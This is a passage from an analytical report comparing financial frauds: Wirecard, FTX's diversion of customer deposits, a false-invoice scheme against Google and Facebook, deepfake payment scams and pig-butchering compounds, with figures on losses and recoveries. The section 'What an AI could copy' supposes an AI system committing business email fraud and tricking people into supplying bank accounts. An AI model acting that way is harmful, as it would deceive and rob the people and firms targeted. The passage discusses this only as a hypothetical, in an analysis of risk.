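Prosecutors have charged two more former board members, Alexander von Knoop and Susanne Steidl, over unsecured loans to business partners. Vindobona's *Wirecard Trial* puts the alleged losses at several hundred million euros. Aussiedlerbote's *Prosecutors are suing two more Wirecard executives* reports that investigators do not believe the two took part in the main fraud. The loans and the €1.1 billion do not account for everything Wirecard raised. Wirecard may have spent some of the rest on buying other companies or repaying older debts.

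### What the large numbers mean

Reports on Wirecard use several very different figures.

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Peak market value | about €24 billion | Claimed value, based on the share price |
| Missing cash | €1.9 billion | Claimed value of money in the trustee accounts |
| Alleged damage | about €3 billion | Roughly the gross inflow from lenders |
| Damage for sentencing | at least €747 million | The minimum loss the judges assume |
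| Possible confiscation | about €46 million | What the three defendants allegedly gained |

Sharecast's *Former Wirecard CEO charged with fraud over firm's collapse* (2022) puts the company's peak market value at €24 billion. Kurier reports that some 50,000 shareholders lost the same amount, but few of them can have paid the peak price. Most had also bought their shares from other investors, so their money never reached Wirecard. The shareholders will probably get nothing back, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

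Reports from the trial now often give the missing cash as €1.7 billion, rather than the €1.9 billion that Wirecard announced in 2020. Neither figure should be added to the lenders' losses because, if the prosecutors are right, the cash was part of the deception that brought in the loans.

Kurier does not explain how the judges arrived at €747 million. Their figure may be lower than the prosecutors' partly because in February 2025 they proposed limiting the case to the ten most important charges. The method of calculation may also have lowered it. German courts usually measure the damage from a fraudulent loan as the sum lent minus what the borrower's promise to repay was worth at that moment. Wirecard had some real business, so its promise was worth something, and the loss would be smaller than the loan. The €747 million is also a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the prosecutors' figure.

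The smallest figure, the amount the court may confiscate if it convicts the defendants, is the best measure of personal gain. According to Antenne Bayern's *Wirecard-Prozess*, the court may take just under €39 million from Braun, a little over €6 million from Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, and more than €600,000 from the former chief accountant. The total is about 1.5 percent of the alleged damage. It excludes anything that people outside the trial received, including Jan Marsalek, the board member responsible for the Asian business, who disappeared in 2020.

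### Critics, reporters and the regulator

The first public attack on Wirecard's accounts came from a German shareholders' association in 2008. The authorities prosecuted two men for not disclosing that they would profit if the shares fell. Wirecard hired the accounting firm EY to look into the criticism, and EY later became its regular auditor.

The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015. The following year, a group calling itself Zatarra Research accused the company of fraud, money laundering and involvement in illegal gambling. Its members were short sellers, investors who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. BaFin, the German financial regulator, investigated them and did not follow up the allegations, according to Landgraf in the weekly *Jungle World*.

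The most damaging evidence came from inside Wirecard. In 2018 Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore, helped start an internal inquiry into suspicious contracts and payments there. He left later that year, and documents from the inquiry reached the *Financial Times*. From 30 January 2019 the newspaper reported that staff had inflated revenue and backdated contracts. Wirecard hired a Singapore law firm to investigate and made some corrections to its 2018 accounts, and EY did not object to them.

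BaFin reacted by protecting the share price. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed. The earlier convictions had given BaFin some reason to distrust short sellers, but it could have investigated both sides, since a short seller's financial interest does not make an accusation false.

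Its measures probably made it easier for Wirecard to raise money. Landgraf writes that the company carried on undisturbed for almost a year and a half and collected several billion euros from investors. The two bonds account for €1.4 billion of that. A paper from the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag (2021) notes that the European Union's securities regulator later found deficiencies in Germany's supervision of Wirecard's accounts.

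In October 2019 the *Financial Times* looked at 34 companies listed in internal documents as customers of one partner. Eight had closed before the payments in question, and 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of hundreds of genuine merchants. Nobody could check this without the merchants' real names.

### KPMG's special audit

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG on 31 October 2019 to investigate the allegations. Previous audits had relied on statements from the partners and balances confirmed by the trustee. KPMG asked for evidence that went further back along the chain of payments:

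- statements and confirmations from the bank that supposedly held the trustee accounts;
- the original records of card transactions;
- the contracts between the partners and their merchants;
- the real names behind the 34 customer labels.

KPMG received none of these for 2016 to 2018. It did find that the balances in Wirecard's books matched those the trustee had confirmed to EY. But this did not independently confirm that the cash existed, because the trustee worked for Wirecard and KPMG saw no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability.

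The trustee ended its contract with Wirecard in the last quarter of 2019, around the time KPMG's investigation began, and stopped answering questions. An Asian law firm took over and supposedly moved the money to two other banks. In March 2020 the investigators visited a branch of one of them, where an employee told them the bank held the money for Wirecard. They also received scanned confirmations addressed to EY. KPMG still wanted confirmation directly from the banks' responsible departments, but had not received it when the investigation ended, supposedly because of the pandemic.

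Other evidence looked much better. Wirecard supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and the totals differed from the partners' statements by no more than 0.017 percent. On another list of 33 supposed customers, KPMG found 32 in official company registers. KPMG hadn't finished its analysis, but so far it had no serious doubts about the data. If the partner business was fictitious, as the court now appears to believe, then agreement between records from the same source is weak evidence that they are real. Software can produce any number of consistent records, but getting a bank to confirm a balance it doesn't hold is much harder.

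KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could neither confirm nor rule out that the revenue existed. It complained that Wirecard had delivered some documents months late and that almost everything it received was an electronic copy. The report showed investors and EY exactly what evidence was missing, but it did not prove fraud.

EY had not yet approved the 2019 accounts when it found in June that the €1.9 billion did not seem to exist. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held it, BDO and BPI, denied any relationship with Wirecard, and the country's central bank said the money had never entered its monetary system, DW reports. Wirecard collapsed within days. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised EY for repeatedly approving the accounts, and one of its members said EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud", according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald.

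### The Munich trial

Prosecutors allege that the conspirators agreed by 2015 at the latest to inflate the accounts, so the alleged fraud lasted about five years. Bellenhaus has confirmed the main points of the prosecution's case. He told the court in November 2026 that Wirecard's figures were "synthetic fictions", according to finanzen.at. He is cooperating and may hope for a lighter sentence, so his account needs support from other evidence. The former chief accountant denies taking part in the fraud. Aussiedlerbote's *Charges brought against another Wirecard boss* describes a separate case, in which prosecutors have charged the former finance chief Burkhard Ley with helping to fake the partner business.

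Braun denies all the charges. He says the partner business was real and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others secretly diverted its profits. He had invested most of his fortune in Wirecard shares, and argues that he would not have done so if he had known the business was fictitious. This is some evidence in his favour, though a manager who expected the deception to continue might also have kept his shares.

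On 14 September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that the court had found no sign that the partner business had existed and no evidence that anyone had diverted profits from it. He called Braun's theory speculative and internally incoherent, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Jaffé has found no trace of the missing money either. Aussiedlerbote's *Testimony* reports that a consultant whose firm advised Wirecard during the crisis testified that the firm had found no proof of the €1.9 billion.

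The evidence that Braun took part in the fraud is less complete than the evidence that the accounts were false. No document has yet proved his involvement beyond doubt. According to finanzen.at, his chat messages were missing when he handed over his phone in 2020, and dozens of foreign witnesses could not be found, refused to testify or never replied.

The dispute also affects how we should measure the fraud. If Braun is right, a small group stole up to €1.9 billion of real profits and may have been free to spend it. If the prosecutors are right, that money never existed, and the fraudsters instead obtained about €3 billion from lenders, much of which went into a loss-making company and little of which is known to have reached them personally. The evidence so far favours the prosecutors' version, in which the fraudsters raised much more money than they could freely spend.

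By early December 2026 the court had sat for 298 days and heard more than 240 witnesses and experts. It plans to give judgment on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026), but Krone's *Wirecard-Urteil soll am 14. Jänner fallen* reports that the date could still slip. Braun, who faces up to 15 years in prison, first wants to speak in his own defence for a full day.

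## FTX and its customers' deposits

Sam Bankman-Fried secretly spent money that customers had deposited at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whereas Wirecard's managers allegedly reported cash that had never existed. Bankman-Fried ran FTX from its founding in 2019 and also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm he had started in 2017. Customers used FTX to trade digital currencies such as Bitcoin, and by 2022 they traded $10 billion to $15 billion a day. In November 2022 they tried to withdraw more money than FTX had, and it went bankrupt within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

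The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. Its opinion, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), summarises the trial evidence. After a guilty verdict, an appeal court reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, so the opinion is not a neutral history. But much of it rests on testimony from Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, which he did not seriously dispute on appeal. The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner to review the many investigations into FTX. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) found them thorough and describes the same methods as the opinion.

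### How the money reached Alameda

To trade on FTX, a customer first sent dollars to a bank account. FTX often directed these payments to accounts that Alameda controlled, including some in the name of its subsidiary North Dimension, and Alameda could spend the money. FTX's database still credited the customer with the same number of dollars. The customer saw the correct balance, could trade with it, and could withdraw it as long as somebody supplied the cash.

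Alameda could also take money through its own accounts on the exchange. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and was its chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges for Alameda into FTX's software:

- Alameda's balance could fall below zero, so it could withdraw more than it had deposited.
- The software never automatically closed Alameda's losing positions.
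- Alameda had a credit line of $65 billion.

Automatic liquidation normally protects an exchange's other customers. Suppose a trader puts up $100, borrows $400 and buys $500 of Bitcoin. If the price falls by 15 percent, the Bitcoin is worth $425, and a further fall of 6 percent would leave too little to repay the loan. The exchange's software therefore sells the Bitcoin while it still covers the debt. FTX did not liquidate Alameda's positions this way, so any losses beyond Alameda's own money fell on the other customers.

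Some of this had an innocent explanation. Alameda was FTX's main market maker, and FTX gave it credit to support its offers to buy and sell. An exchange may reasonably allow a market maker to run a negative balance for a while. The $65 billion size of the credit line is much harder to justify. Customers' balances never exceeded $25 billion between January 2021 and the collapse, so Alameda could have drawn all of them without reaching its limit. FTX had also told customers that it did not invest their assets, and it misled its investors about Alameda's privileges.

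### FTT as collateral

Alameda's debts looked safer than they were because it held a large amount of FTT, a digital token that FTX had created in 2019. Customers who held FTT paid lower trading fees. FTX also promised to spend part of its fee income buying and destroying tokens, which should have supported the price. It issued 350 million tokens and kept half. Before public trading began, it reported selling about 73 million at 10 to 80 cents each. In September 2021 the price reached about $85.

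FTX could create these tokens at almost no cost, but Alameda's holding appeared to be worth billions of dollars at the market price. Alameda listed the tokens as assets and used them as collateral. According to Cleary, investigators also found that people at FTX had artificially propped up the price.

Alameda could not have sold its tokens for anything like their stated value. A balance sheet that leaked in November 2022 listed assets of $14.6 billion, of which FTT made up $5.8 billion, or 40 percent. All the FTT in circulation was worth only about $5.1 billion. The market price reflected trades in much smaller quantities, and buyers would not have taken as much as Alameda held at that price. FTT's value also depended on the success of FTX, so if customers lost confidence in the exchange, the collateral would lose its value just when they needed it.

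### Who knew

Four people carried out the central fraud: Bankman-Fried, Wang, Alameda's head Caroline Ellison, and FTX's head of engineering Nishad Singh. The last three pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. A fifth executive, Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to crimes involving political donations and unlicensed money transfers. Cleary concluded that a "limited and tight-knit group of executives" had committed most of the fraud.

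Madoff needed staff to invent trades for thousands of accounts. FTX's customers really were trading with each other, and its software recorded the trades, so most employees could do their jobs without learning where the deposits had gone. Secrecy was also easier because the company was badly organised; it did not have a complete list of its employees when it went bankrupt.

Cleary describes several whistleblower complaints about FTX, including one alleging that it was mixing customers' money with its own. FTX paid to settle some of the complaints, and the lawyers who later reviewed them found no evidence that it had investigated any. In one case, a lawyer sued FTX in 2019, alleging money laundering and market manipulation. FTX paid more than $3 million to settle his claims and hire him, but there is no sign that he did any legal work for it.

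FTX and its affiliates also hired 195 outside law firms, auditors, accountants and other professional firms between 2017 and 2022. Their involvement may have reassured people, but Bankman-Fried admitted that he had not told the lawyers who arranged loans from Alameda to him and other executives that the money came from FTX's customers. Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him to find legal justifications for the missing money and was "not surprised at all" when Sun told him that the facts supported none of them.

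### What the money paid for

The accounting professor Peter Easton traced the money through bank statements, FTX's database and cryptocurrency records. According to Easton, in *FTX Failure*, FTX owed its customers $11.3 billion in ordinary currency at the peak in June 2022. The bank accounts of FTX, Alameda and North Dimension together held $2.3 billion. He divided the $11.3 billion as follows:

| Use | Amount ($m) |
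|---|---|
| Stakes in companies and funds | about 3,850 |
| Transfers to brokerage accounts | 971 |
| Paper Bird, a company belonging to Bankman-Fried | 413 |
| Expenses | 306 |
| Property | 229 |
| Payments to insiders | 195 |
| Guarding Against Pandemics, a political group | 21 |
| FTX's charitable foundation | 19 |
| Other uses | about 3,100 |
| Still in the bank | about 2,300 |

The rounded amounts add up to slightly more than $11.3 billion. The political group's $21 million is only part of the political spending. Ellison testified that customers' money also went through Bankman-Fried's lobbying organisation to congressional candidates and political committees, and Singh signed blank cheques that helped hide the source of donations.

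Customers' money was mixed with money from investors and lenders, so any such breakdown involves some judgement. Some individual payments are easier to follow. On 27 June 2022 Alameda received $50 million, which Easton traced to customers' deposits, and 31 seconds later it sent the money to Modulo Capital, a trading firm. By 26 September Modulo had received $450 million.

Of the frauds examined so far, FTX provides the clearest evidence of large amounts of free cash. Stakes in companies, property, payments to insiders, and the political and charitable gifts in the table total more than $4 billion. A few of these may have helped the fraud by improving Bankman-Fried's reputation, but he didn't need a minority stake in a bitcoin-mining company or hundreds of millions of dollars of property to keep customers from withdrawing. Unlike Madoff, he had no invented returns to pay out, since FTX's customers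 kept money there mainly to trade.

Other spending did help to keep the fraud going. The collapse of the cryptocurrency Luna in May 2022 damaged the whole market, and Alameda's lenders began to demand their money back. According to Easton, Alameda repaid about $6.6 billion between May and November, including about $4.5 billion from FTX's customers. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay lenders with customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. By the time of the bankruptcy, Alameda owed outside lenders only $1.3 billion.

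Bankman-Fried also used customers' money to buy out a competitor's stake in FTX. Binance, another large exchange, had invested in 2019, and FTX bought back its shares in July 2021 for more than $2 billion. Easton traced at least $1 billion of this to customers. FTX paid part of the price in FTT, which left Binance with a large number of these tokens.

### The stake in Anthropic

Bankman-Fried used $500 million of the diverted money to buy shares in Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. He was then a celebrated billionaire, and investors valued his exchange at $32 billion, so he could invest openly, without hiding behind intermediaries.

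The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in two rounds in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which was more than two and a half times the purchase price and about a sixth of what FTX's customers had lost. White writes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that the investment substantially helped to repay customers. But the shares were in a private company, and Bankman-Fried could hardly have sold them in the few days he had in November 2022.

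### Valuation, losses and forfeiture

Fortune (2023) reports that FTX was valued at $32 billion in early 2022. This is a claimed value, because investors bought only a small part of the company at that price and relied on false information. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried had told him to falsify and backdate FTX's revenue figures. The investors actually lost $1.7 billion.

Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, put customers' losses at about $8 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). With investors' losses included, the total was $11 billion. Kaplan refused to subtract money the victims might later recover.

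Several other sources estimate how much customers were missing. *FTX Bankruptcy Team Says the Exchange Owed Customers $8.7B* (2023) reports that about $6.4 billion of that amount was misappropriated currency and stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Singh testified that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX when he raised the matter with Bankman-Fried. These figures measure different things at different times, and customers' balances changed with every deposit and withdrawal and with the price of cryptocurrency. Gross inflow is not very informative either, because it counts the same money again each time a customer withdraws and redeposits it.

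Kaplan also ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11.02 billion, a debt to the government based on the proceeds of the crimes. Bankman-Fried says he will never come close to paying it. He argued on appeal that the court should have counted only the difference between what investors paid for FTX shares and what the shares would have been worth without the fraud. The appeal court said he had not shown that the shares would have been worth anything.

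### The run of November 2022

Few outsiders expected FTX to fail. On 20 October 2022 a court approved its purchase of assets from Voyager Digital, a bankrupt cryptocurrency firm. Senior FTX executives had known since at least August that customers' money was missing. Bankman-Fried testified that he learned only in October that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion.

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published Alameda's leaked balance sheet, showing the public for the first time how much of the trading firm's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. According to Easton, FTX's cryptocurrency wallets held $10.1 billion less than its customers' total balances on 1 November.

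Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, announced on 6 November that Binance would sell its remaining FTT, the tokens it had received when FTX bought out its stake in FTX. Other holders rushed to sell, and the announcement helped start a run on FTX as customers hurried to withdraw their money.

On 7 November, when FTX was already looking for emergency funding, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." The same day, a lawyer for FTX told Voyager's lawyers that FTX was "rock solid". He later said that he had not heard about its difficulties at the time.

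On 8 November, FTX stopped most withdrawals and Binance agreed in principle to buy it. Binance dropped the plan on 9 November. At a meeting that day, Ellison told Alameda's staff that the firm had repaid its lenders with FTX customers' money and that Bankman-Fried had made the decision. An employee secretly recorded the meeting. Regulators in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, froze the assets of its local subsidiary on 10 November.

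On 11 November, nine days after the balance sheet was published, Bankman-Fried resigned, and FTX, Alameda and many related companies filed for bankruptcy. That night somebody stole $432 million of FTX's remaining cryptocurrency, according to The Block. The Block also reports that Alameda kept the key to $600 million of cryptocurrency with no note of what it was for. The thief seems to have exploited poor computer security, without having to gain any customer's trust.

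### The solvency defence

Bankman-Fried has never accepted that he stole the money. He told the jury that his biggest mistake was not having a team to manage risk. He said he had believed that Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, including the $8 billion it owed FTX, by about $10 billion, and that customers could therefore be repaid. On this view, FTX had enough assets but could not turn them into cash fast enough. On appeal, he added that many of his investments had since become profitable, and complained that Kaplan had stopped him from giving the jury the full story.

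The Second Circuit rejected this defence as a matter of law. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court had held that a person commits fraud by using an important lie to obtain someone's money or property, whether or not they intend the victim to lose anything overall. Parker applied this rule to FTX, concluding that its customers were defrauded "as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda", however strongly he believed he could return it. The investments' later value was therefore irrelevant to his guilt. The court also noted that the jury had convicted him even though he had been able to tell them about his belief in Alameda's assets.

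Bankman-Fried also argued that because FTX offered trading with borrowed money, its customers had agreed to give up the use of their assets temporarily. The court replied that only some customers had chosen this, and that none had agreed to have their assets transferred to Alameda under false pretences.

The ruling does not settle whether FTX was solvent. White reports that Judge Maria Araújo Kahn said at the hearing that Sam Bankman-Fried's misrepresentations were "not to solvency, but liquidity". FTX had promised customers that their money was there and that nobody was using it, and an exchange could break that promise while still owning plenty of assets.

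The economic argument that FTX was solvent is also weak. By Bankman-Fried's own account, Alameda's surplus fell from nearly $10 billion to slightly above zero within days. Much of the surplus had therefore depended on market prices that held only while people trusted FTX. Selling the assets to repay customers would have pushed those prices down further.

Kaplan had already denied Bankman-Fried a new trial on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). Bankman-Fried could still ask the Supreme Court to hear his case, and he has applied for a presidential pardon. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reports that he is eligible for release in 2044.

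### Repayment at 2022 prices

FTX's customers have recovered far more than they expected in November 2022. In October 2024 the bankruptcy court approved a plan that promised most of them about 119 percent of their claims. Payments began in February 2025 and passed $7 billion by the end of September 2025. As late as June 2026, the Second Circuit said only that many victims "may be made whole".

The plan fixed each claim in dollars at cryptocurrency prices on the day of the bankruptcy. Bitcoin cost about $17,000 then and more than $90,000 when repayments began. A customer who had left one Bitcoin at FTX would receive about $20,000, less than a quarter of the new price.

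An invented example shows how an exchange can be unable to repay its customers and later appear to have had enough to do so. The exchange owes customers 100 coins worth $20 each, or $2,000 in total. It has 10 coins left, has spent $500 of the customers' money on shares in a private company, and has lost the rest. If all the customers ask for their coins at once, it can return one in ten.

The exchange goes bankrupt, which stops withdrawals and gives the new managers time to sell its assets. Two years later, each coin is worth $100. The 10 coins bring in $1,000 and the shares $1,300, so the managers can pay $2,300, or 115 percent of the claims. But the customers' 100 coins would now be worth $10,000, so the customers recover only 23 percent of that value.

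FTX's customers had taken a similar risk without knowing it. If cryptocurrency and Anthropic's shares had fallen after 2022, the estate would have had much less to repay them with. Some of Bankman-Fried's investments did well once the estate had time to hold and sell them, but FTX had promised customers their money on demand.

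## False invoices sent to Google and Facebook

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, obtained more than $120 million from Google and Facebook by using the name of Quanta Computer, a large Taiwanese manufacturer that sold hardware to both. He relied on the trust they already had in Quanta, whereas Madoff and Bankman-Fried spent years building the reputations that led people to trust them with money. Between about 2013 and 2015, Google and Facebook received emails that seemed to come from Quanta's staff, with instructions to pay into accounts in Latvia and Cyprus that Rimasauskas controlled.

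American prosecutors never named the companies, but Bloomberg's *Scammer Gets Five Years for $120 Million Theft From Facebook and Google* identifies the two victims, and Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m* identifies the supplier. Lithuanian authorities arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017 and extradited him to New York that August. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in March 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Pleads Guilty To Wire Fraud*, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison that December.

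### Why the companies paid

The forged invoices seem to have gone mainly to banks, though the case is usually described as one of false invoices sent to Google and Facebook. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft*, the emails redirected money the two companies owed for goods and services. Rimasauskas used forged invoices, contracts and letters to satisfy banks that might otherwise have questioned such large transfers.

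An employee who checked the emails against the company's own records would have found little wrong. Quanta was a real supplier, the debt was real, and the sums were normal because both companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with Quanta. The emails were false only about who would receive the money, and Rimasauskas had disguised this by registering a Latvian company with the same name as the supplier, so the name on the account looked right.

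The Justice Department's statements do not describe what checks the companies made. A call to Quanta on a number already on file could have shown that the accounts were not Quanta's, but apparently nobody made one in time. The SEC failed to get the same kind of independent confirmation in Madoff's case. The banks made a similar mistake if they relied on the forged papers, because the papers came from the man they needed to check.

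When a fraudster redirects payment of a real debt, the real supplier goes unpaid and will eventually ask why. The statements don't explain how the companies discovered the fraud, but a reminder from Quanta is an obvious possibility. This kind of fraud probably has to succeed before the supplier asks about the missing money, whereas a Ponzi scheme can keep its victims content for decades by paying them.

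### How much he kept

Gross inflow was a little over $120 million. Net loss was about the same, since there is no sign that Rimasauskas paid anything back before the fraud was discovered. Spread over two or three years, this is $40 million to $60 million a year, though the money may have arrived in a few large payments.

The companies later recovered most of the money. When prosecutors announced the arrest, they said quick action by the companies and their banks had led to "recovery of much of the stolen funds" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Lithuanian Man Arrested For Theft Of Over $100 Million*). The judge ordered Rimasauskas to pay $26.5 million in restitution. Restitution normally covers what victims are still missing, so the companies had probably recovered more than $90 million by then.

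He also had to forfeit $49.7 million. Forfeiture is usually based on the proceeds of a crime, so this may be closer to what he personally obtained, but the Justice Department's statement does not explain the figure. It is also unclear how much he could have spent at any moment. He moved the money quickly between accounts in several countries, but most of it seems to have stayed within reach of the authorities.

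### What an AI could copy

Rimasauskas's victims did not need to meet him, like him or know who he was. Everything that persuaded them arrived in writing, and a language model can write a plausible business email. An AI system's lack of a public reputation would make Madoff's fraud hard to repeat, but it would matter much less here because Quanta's reputation made the emails believable.

The scheme also seems to have needed few people, and nothing in the Justice Department's statements suggests a staff the size of Madoff's. The statements name only Rimasauskas and don't identify who wrote the emails, though Bloomberg mentions accomplices.

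Other parts of the scheme required a legal identity. Somebody had to register the Latvian company, open its bank accounts and pass the banks' identity checks, which also left the police with a person to arrest. An AI system would need a human accomplice for these steps, or would have to trick somebody into providing an account.

Fraudsters already do the latter, as a case in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri received false payment instructions and sent more than $1.3 million to an account. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the first fraud and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money. The fraudsters had found someone else to hold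 the account, but they lost the much larger payment because they used it again.

### Business email compromise in the FBI's figures

The FBI classes schemes like Rimasauskas's as business email compromise. The category also includes frauds in which someone breaks into a real email account, and victims can be individuals as well as businesses. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre recorded just over $3 billion in losses from these frauds, second only to investment fraud. Most of the money went by bank transfer.

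| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Complaints of business email compromise rose by 15 percent between 2023 and 2025, but losses rose by only 3 percent, so the average loss per complaint fell. Losses from investment fraud nearly doubled over the same period. If better AI tools have made business email compromise more profitable, the effect is hard to see in these totals. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only about $30 million of the 2025 losses from business email compromise, though victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used it.

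Rimasauskas obtained about as much as the losses reported in 975 average complaints in 2025. The typical fraud is probably smaller than the average, because a few very large losses raise the average. An AI system might try to make up for small sums by sending thousands of emails, but it would need accounts to receive the payments, and each victim who reports a fraud gives banks a chance to freeze an account.

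An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 it acted in 3,900 cases, some involving other kinds of fraud, and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. A fraudster therefore cannot count on keeping a payment that has reached his account. But the 58 percent success rate covers only cases in which the FBI had a chance to intervene, so it does not apply to fraud in general. The $679 million was only about 3 percent of all losses reported to the complaint centre that year.

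The FBI's figures leave out a lot of losses because they include only those that victims choose to report in complaints. A company may prefer to absorb a loss quietly rather than admit that it paid the wrong account. Most of the complaints also come from the United States, so the $3 billion is not a worldwide total.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about 7.1 times the total reported to the FBI. At the same ratio, losses from business email compromise would be nearly $22 billion. But the group's estimate for cryptocurrency losses is also about 7.1 times the FBI's, which suggests that the group multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same number. Companies and individuals may report fraud at very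 different rates, so the group's estimate is weak evidence about losses from business email compromise.

### The video call at Arup

In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to fraudsters after a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. Police said the employee was the only real person on the call (RTHK, 2024). The others were deepfakes, recordings that AI has generated or altered to imitate a real person. The city's police had never seen a false video conference used in this way, according to the South China Morning Post.

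The fraud began with an email, supposedly from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain, about confidential transactions. The employee was suspicious at first, but the call overcame his doubts, according to Fortune (2024). He then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The Standard reports that he made them within a week and that the fraud came to light about a week later, when he contacted the head office in Britain. Again, the request was checked with its supposed source only after the money had gone. Rimasauskas took about $1 million a week on average, so the Arup fraud was much faster while it lasted.

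The technology played a smaller part in the fraud than headlines suggested. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, an official reply to a legislator in June 2024, states that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, probably using public videos of the officer they imitated. The fake chief financial officer gave the employee instructions but did not converse with him. The fraudster then made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by instant message.

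Synthetic video replaced the faces and voices of human impersonators, but people seem to have done most of the other work, including choosing the company, preparing the recording, sending the messages and arranging for five accounts to receive the money. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that police had made no arrests by early February, and police were still investigating in June.

Arup's loss was also unusually large. By the end of May 2024, Hong Kong police had recorded only three fraud cases involving deepfakes. In one, a group used face-swapping software to apply for loans worth HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people. In the third case, a fake chief financial officer spoke to a trading company employee on a video call for nearly 30 minutes and told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million, about 2 percent of what Arup lost.

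### Imitation on a larger scale

In an indictment made public in November 2026, American prosecutors allege that three men and their associates used similar methods to target thousands of businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. They allegedly stole about $129 million, close to Rimasauskas's total. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* reports that they used AI to imitate chief executives' voices, and sometimes their faces, on calls. No court has yet tested the allegations.

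The six successful thefts in the indictment come to about $32 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the group's other thefts were as large, about 24 of the thousands of companies it approached would have paid. The number is probably higher, because prosecutors may have chosen the largest losses, but most of the targets evidently did not pay. Rimasauskas obtained nearly as much as the whole group from only two companies, both of which owed large sums to the company he pretended to work for.

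Humans still had important roles in the alleged scheme. After the fake chief executive spoke to an employee, a member of the group posed as a lawyer handling the deal and gave payment instructions. One defendant, Jacob Soall, mostly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script, according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026). The other two allegedly laundered the money, and one boasted of doing such work since 1994. Police abroad have arrested all three men, and the United States is seeking their extradition.

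One of the failed attempts targeted a large New York investment bank in October 2024. An employee believed the impersonators and authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it before any money left.

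## Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are guarded sites, mostly in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and many of the workers are prisoners. The compounds take fairly small sums from a very large number of people, whereas Rimasauskas took more than $120 million from two companies. The most common method is the relationship investment scam, also called pig butchering because the scammer "fattens" the victim before taking everything.

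### How the scam works

The US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), a court filing against the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, describes the usual course of a scam. A stranger with an invented identity messages the victim, often pretending to have the wrong number, and keeps the conversation going for days, weeks or months. Once the victim trusts the stranger, the conversation turns to investment. The victim then sends money to a fake trading site, which the scammers control and which shows false profits.

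The scammers usually allow a small early withdrawal, which convinces many victims that the site is genuine. When a victim asks for a larger sum, the supposed account manager demands taxes or fees first, and eventually the scammers stop replying. Griffin and Mei, two finance researchers at the University of Texas, traced the small early payments through public cryptocurrency records. *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* reports more than 32,000 of these payments a year to exchanges popular with American and European investors, while another draft of their study reports more than 98,000.

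In a hypothetical example, a victim deposits $1,000, withdraws $200 and then deposits $50,000. The site shows a balance of $80,000. The victim tries to withdraw it, pays a false tax bill of $8,000 and hears nothing more. The claimed value is $80,000, the gross inflow is $59,000 and the net loss is $58,800. The scammers had to return less than half a percent of what they took, while a Ponzi scheme may have to return most of what it takes in.

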